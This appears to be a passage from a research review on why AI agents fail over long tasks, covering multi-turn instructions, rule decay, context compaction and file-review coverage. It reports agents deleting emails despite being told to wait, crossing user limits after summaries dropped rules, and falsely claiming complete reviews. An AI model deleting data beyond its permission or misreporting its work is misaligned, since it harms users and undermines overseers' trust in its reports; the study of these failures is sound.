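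Few studies trace an agent's failure to the way a model represents position. Most show only that agents do worse as tasks get longer, which can happen for many reasons.

### Long execution and earlier mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed planning from a long task. Models were given a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and write the new total. The model therefore has to use the latest total, not an older one.

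All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without reasoning. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong. When the history had no mistakes, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Adding mistakes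 lowered accuracy even in those large models, which suggests that earlier mistakes do harm separately from the length of the text.

Earlier mistakes didn't affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that answered directly, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. An agent that forgets to ask about one file may similarly become more likely to forget again, but the experiment didn't test rules of this kind.

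With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping a tally of 60 files should be easier than this, but an agent working on real files has to take different actions for them, and each action can go wrong.

Newer models still fail on long tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Failures accumulated over six segments, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 47% of runs and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 16%. These averages don't show whether a segment gets harder because it comes late in the run.

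In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes that run through a series of steps. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but the drop was much smaller when the model ran in OpenAI's Codex software. The length at which a model fails can therefore depend on the software used to run it.

Repeated commands may be a more specific sign that an agent has lost its place. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that on software-rebuilding tasks, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands in the first 40 steps repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an agent also repeats commands when it sensibly reruns a test after every edit.

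### Instructions spread over several messages

In the running example, the rule and the task come in different messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied a simpler version of this situation in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, a problem about making snowballs gives the production rate in one message, the target in another and the melting rate in a third.

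When an instruction was split across several turns, scores across 15 models and six kinds of task were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Putting the same pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording wasn't the main problem. Models often answered before they had all the information and then relied too much on those early answers. They also gave too little weight to the middle turns.

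For two models and four of the tasks, the researchers tried repeating all the pieces in a final message:

| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Repeating all the information together at the end of the text recovered only about half of the loss. The position of the instructions can't explain the other half. The earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers, is a more likely cause.

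Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance in multi-turn conversations to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets it. Training can remove most of this drop. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to reach 92–100% of their single-message performance, so the drop isn't a fixed limit of the architecture.

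### Early rules that lose their force

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested compliance with rules given near the start of a simulated debugging session. At turn 2, the model read a file of eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Later, the user asked for a detailed report.

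Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Two of the three other models with comparable data showed the same pattern. Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules.

Gamage's explanation is that attention to the rules weakens as the text grows. But the model can also copy the incident number from its own earlier replies, while avoiding bullet points leaves no text to copy. A control on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also suggests that length alone doesn't explain the errors. Adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions made these models break more rules, and Gamage attributes 62% to 100% of this effect to the content of the descriptions.

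A rule can also disappear from the context. When the context window is nearly full, many agents replace the earlier text with a summary, a process called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives 95% of the window as a typical threshold. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until told. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Simon Willison's weblog quotes Yue as saying that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost the original instruction.

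Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue". The summary had lost the rule in 28 of those 30 sessions, and kept it in only 25 of the full 100.

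Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so even a recent, explicit rule didn't always prevent them. One summary had changed the task to deleting promotional emails, which could conflict with the repeated rule.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of summarising. Agents never crossed the user's limits when they had the full text or a summary that kept those limits, but they did in 87% of cases when the summary left the limits out. This result doesn't need a positional explanation, because the agent can't attend to a rule that is no longer in its text. Position can still affect which rules a summary keeps. Wang and colleagues found that summaries usually kept rules more often when the rules came late in the text, and lost more rules as the text grew.

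### Knowing whether every item was handled

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, tested whether models can combine information from many short items. One version uses text messages with dates and user numbers, and asks, for example, how many are spam or whether spam became more common after a certain date. A text of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 2,100 such messages. If the right number is $y$ and the model answers $\hat{y}$, it scores

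$$0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|},$$

so an answer that is off by one scores 0.75 and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. The table gives average scores out of 100 over all the questions, including those that don't ask for a number:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
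| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Writing the correct label beside every item raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. The main difficulty was therefore finding the relevant items and combining them, rather than classifying them.

Many of the lost points, however, came from unanswered questions rather than miscounts. With texts of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 83%, though GPT-5.2 was right more often than GPT-5 on the questions it attempted. Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions at this length because its reasoning reached the output limit. It may have failed to track how many output tokens it had left, or it may have had no information about the limit. Testing whether it can track this would require telling it the limit and asking at different points how many tokens remain.

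The number of items seems to affect performance more than the length of the text does. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on batches of items that the models could process well one at a time. Performance fell slightly with about 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger batches. If files behave like the items in these tests, performance would fall slightly on a batch of 60 files.

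A miscount can also affect a tool call. Ait Hou and colleagues reused lists of 10 to 15 items, but told the models to output the number of arguments they would pass to a tool. Across 120 prompts, Qwen2.5 32B was 90 percentage points more accurate on even-length lists than on odd-length ones, compared with 88 points for the usual question. For Gemma 2 27B, the gap was 20 points, compared with 27 points for the usual question.

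In a paragraph about warehouse inventory, Gemma still had a gap of 23 points, but Qwen was right only 13% of the time even when the count was an even number. The models wrote down a number in one pass and no later action depended on it, so the test can't show how often such an error spoils an agent's work.

Agents often skip files they are asked to review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code that fitted within their context windows. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, covered every file in 47% of its runs.

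In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Losing count could produce these results, but so could deciding to read only some files and then misreporting it. Asking the agent to list the unread files before it writes its report would help distinguish these explanations.

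### What outside aids fix, and what they can break

A program can count 60 files exactly, but if the agent gives it the wrong folder or search pattern, it will count the wrong files. In another part of Oolong, models answer questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code for up to five steps. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. One likely reason is that code can't count events that the search didn't find.

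Printed line numbers spare the agent from counting lines, but they go out of date. If the agent inserts three lines near the top of a file, the old line 40 becomes line 43. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports on 640 edits to Python files. Edits by line number silently went wrong 99% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits that quote the surrounding text. The files had presumably changed after the numbers were assigned, since line numbers from an unchanged file wouldn't fail this often. An agent can avoid this problem by rereading the file after every edit or by working from the bottom up.

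An agent that quotes the text it wants to replace doesn't need line numbers, but the same text can occur more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) applied 97 known correct edits this way, and 11 failed, all because the quoted text appeared more than once and the program changed the first match. Some coding agents now reject a quotation that matches more than one place, while others accept approximate matches, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). In *Look Before You Leap*, approximate matching silently failed on 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts.

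Exact matching fails more visibly, often because of a difference in spacing, but the agent still has to respond sensibly to the error. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that tried 183 text replacements on one file without success. A quotation can also point to the wrong place. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), review comments that quoted the wrong line lowered some models' accuracy by 31.5 to 71.4 percentage points, because the models edited the quoted line.

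A checklist lets the agent look up which files remain instead of remembering them. It works best if a program creates it from the folder and marks a file as done only after checking the result. If the agent writes the list itself, it can leave out a file, and checking every entry on the list won't reveal the omission. *Harness-Bench* (2026) describes a similar failure. An agent collecting application documents failed to download one attachment and recorded it as missing. It later verified the files it had without noticing the omission. The same model did not make this mistake with different agent software.

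Summaries can lose both rules and their order. A summary that includes "ask before deleting" and "remove obsolete files" may not show which instruction came later, or whether it replaced the other. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model read every user message and keep a separate list of rules, which they added after the summary. The list preserved 90% to 95% of the rules and, on questions with two possible answers, raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Such a list also has to record changes, or the agent may keep following a rule the user has withdrawn.

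The surest way to protect the user's files is with a program that doesn't rely on the model's memory. In *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), a program stores an obstacle's location outside the conversation and helps check the route before the robot arm moves. For the 60 files, a program could hold each delete command until the user approves it. The agent could still destroy a file by overwriting it unless the program also checked for that.

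### How to tell a positional failure from other causes

Suppose the agent deletes file 41 without asking. It may have failed to find the earlier rule to ask first, or treated the request to remove obsolete files as permission. The files' contents may have distracted it, or its plan may have omitted the step of asking. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) adds the possibility that a model retains a rule but breaks it under social pressure.

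*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) sorts failed runs into seven categories. Sorting runs by what went wrong is useful, but it doesn't identify the cause inside the model. On simulated physical tasks, GPT-5 models' success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest, which by itself is compatible with all the causes above. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines on long tasks.

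A better control would save the agent's complete state just before it deals with file 41, then restart it many times with one change:

| Change to the saved run | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| Change the distance to the rule in the position signal, but keep the text the same | Position |
| Replace the text between the rule and the task with neutral text of equal length | Distraction |
| Give the agent the next step of a correct plan | Planning |
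| State that the request to remove files doesn't cancel the rule | Ambiguity |
| Correct the agent's earlier mistakes in the history | Earlier errors |

The researchers need to compare each change with the unmodified run, and to test some changes together because the causes can interact. In a separate copy, they could ask the agent to state the rule. If it states the rule correctly but still deletes the file, simple forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

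If changing only the position signal altered how often the agent deleted the file, that would be direct evidence that position was a cause. Researchers could then look for the mechanism by patching the activations that encode the order of the two instructions and checking whether the agent treats the other instruction as current. Both steps require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can't do them on closed models such as Claude Fable or GPT-6.
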